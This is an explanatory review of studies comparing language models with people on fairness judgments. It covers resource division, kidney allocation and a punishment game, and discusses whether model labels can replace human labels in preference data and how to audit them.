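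A language model can label easy questions cheaply and test a questionnaire before anyone pays for human answers. If the model misreads a chart or picks an option that is worse for everyone, the wording may need work. But researchers can learn little from easy questions about how much total benefit people would give up for equality.

### The question decides the standard

People in the pirate study answered very differently when they could swap a share than when they were asked whether it was acceptable. Most models also kept fewer shares than they called acceptable, but DeepSeek-R1 kept more (46% against 25%), partly because it turned down many swaps that would have hurt another pirate.

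To find out why, Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models, using another language model to identify the main standard applied in each answer. When a model saw only its own bundle, it usually checked whether the bundle was worth a quarter of the treasure. When it could swap, it mostly reasoned about its own gain. When it was asked whether its share was acceptable and could see how the other pirates valued the bundles, it usually checked for envy. The models used the same kind of reasoning across all the questions only when the division was envy-free. A second language model largely agreed with these classifications, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

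Personas also changed some answers sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 37% of bundles worth at least half of all the goods when the prompt described it as a generous person, down from 100%. Phi-4-14B's acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100% to 3% when the prompt described it as selfish. Han and colleagues found that personas did not consistently raise or lower acceptance across models and standards, so a developer could not correct for a persona with one adjustment.

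The models in most earlier studies of resource division, Han and colleagues note, acted as outside planners. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 the division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people, and asked for the fairest solution. One of their own examples shows the choices. Two people value three goods as follows:

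| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If the first person gets good 3, the second gets good 1, and good 2 is thrown away, the outcome is perfectly equal, at 35 each. If the first person instead gets good 1 and the second gets good 2, the outcome is 45 and 40, which is envy-free and better for both. Adding good 3 to the second person's bundle raises that person to 65, but the first person would then prefer that bundle to their own.

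People often chose the most equal division available. The models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of finished divisions, they consistently chose the equal ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of finding an equal division, not from a different view of fairness. This is mildly encouraging for preference learning, where models compare finished options. It also means that a model's own divisions are a poor guide to the labels it would give.

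The same separation appears in newer models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, some both with and without extended reasoning. In the test scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. People's ratings of how responsible that patient was for the habit averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models' ratings averaged 4.43.

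In scenarios that also asked who should get the kidney, 68% of people chose the patient without the habit. The models did so in only 9% of answers with extended reasoning and 25% without it, and mostly chose to decide at random. They also rated a decision based on the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. A developer who had checked the models only on responsibility would have concluded that they judged like people.

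Labels from these models would train a system on a view that most of the people surveyed did not share. That view is still respectable. Many people think a hospital should not punish patients for past habits, and Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce do not claim that the majority is right.

### Firm answers to divisive questions

The preference for random choice is surprising, because Dickerson and colleagues had found that models rarely chose to flip a coin between two kidney patients when offered the option, while people chose it much more often. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce got the same result with several wordings of the random option, so they attribute the difference from the earlier study to the scenario. Their two patients differ only in the habit, whereas the earlier ones differed in age, drinking and dependants. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

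Language models gave nearly uniform answers to questions that divide people. Across 14 choices about which patient should get a kidney, 17% of human answers went against the majority. Dickerson and colleagues found that the figure for eight models was between 0.2% and 6%, even though they asked each question 60 times with a setting that allows answers to vary. Asking one model many times is therefore no substitute for asking many people. The models also tended to decide by a single attribute, whatever the patients' other attributes were. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while people would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

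*Outraged AI* found a similarly rigid rule in a game about punishment. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,159 adults and four language models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as punishing required more points.

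The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high however unequal the split became. The cost of punishing generally affected them less than it affected people, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the two older-style models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. A model loses nothing real when it spends points, so its low sensitivity to cost is hard to interpret. Its response to inequality matters more for labelling. To estimate inequality aversion, a developer needs to know how much worse a 20:10 split is than a 16:14 split, and cannot learn this from a model that treats the two alike.

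Liu and colleagues also found that asking people and models to report their emotions before deciding increased punishment in both. Prompting a language model to reflect on its reaction first may therefore produce harsher labels.

### Training the substitute on human answers

A developer could try to correct these differences by training the language model on human labels. Han and colleagues tried this with two models, training them on 1,190 answers from the pirate study and testing them on 310 others. Phi-4-14B became more accurate on two sets of questions about acceptability, but only because it now answered yes to all of them. It did not improve on the questions about swapping, and Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on those fell by more than 40%.

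Han and colleagues attribute the uniformity of the answers to the small dataset. Part of it may also arise because, for models that allow it, they used a setting that always returns the most probable reply. With that setting, a model that had learned that 73% of people accept a share would still answer yes every time. A developer could instead read the model's probabilities to check whether it had learned the spread of views or only the most common one.

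Dickerson and colleagues had more success with 3,960 choices from 132 people. Training raised the accuracy of their best model, Qwen-3-14B, on new choices from 58% to 77%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

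A simple decision tree trained on the same human choices scored 78% and 64% on the two versions, so the language model added little once the developer had paid for the human labels. A language model may be more useful when the options are long written descriptions, which a decision tree cannot process.

### Sharing the work between people and models

The natural compromise is for people to label the contested comparisons and a language model to label the rest, with people checking a sample of the model's labels. Suppose a project has 20,000 comparisons, a tenth of them contested, and each human label takes a minute. Labelling each contested comparison once would take 33 hours, and labelling each five times would take 167. Even the five-label option would take half as long as having people label all 20,000 comparisons once, and it would show how much people disagree on the contested ones,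 where disagreement matters most.

Finding the contested questions is the hard part. A language model's hesitation is a poor guide, because the models in the first kidney study rarely hesitated and the trained ones were bad at choosing when to flip a coin. Agreement between several models is not a much better guide. Most of the models in the 2026 kidney study chose a random draw, so a developer who relied on their consensus would have marked the question as settled.

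Sorting questions by their structure is safer. If one option is better for everybody, as (4, 4) is compared with (3, 1), a short program can label the question without a language model. If more equality reduces the total benefit, as with (4, 4) and (9, 1), people should answer the question. For cases described in words, without numerical benefits, a developer could have several people answer a small random sample and see which kinds of question they disagree on.

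None of the language-model studies above tests such a scheme from start to finish, but some earlier results are relevant. The model that Dorner and colleagues trained to extend people's labels to other pairs of comments was far less reliable on the less common answer. The check by Hall and colleagues was a small human audit. With 100 labels, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, and all three auditors had worked on the project.

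An audit should also report results separately for easy and contested questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are easy and a model matches the human majority on 98% of them, but on only 40% of the other 100, which require a choice between equality and total benefit. Its overall agreement is 92%, even though it disagrees with the majority on most of the contested questions. An audit of 100 random labels would include only about ten of those questions, so the developer should sample more of them. The developer should also hide the model's label until the auditor has answered, because seeing it could sway the answer, as displayed scores did in the vehicle game.
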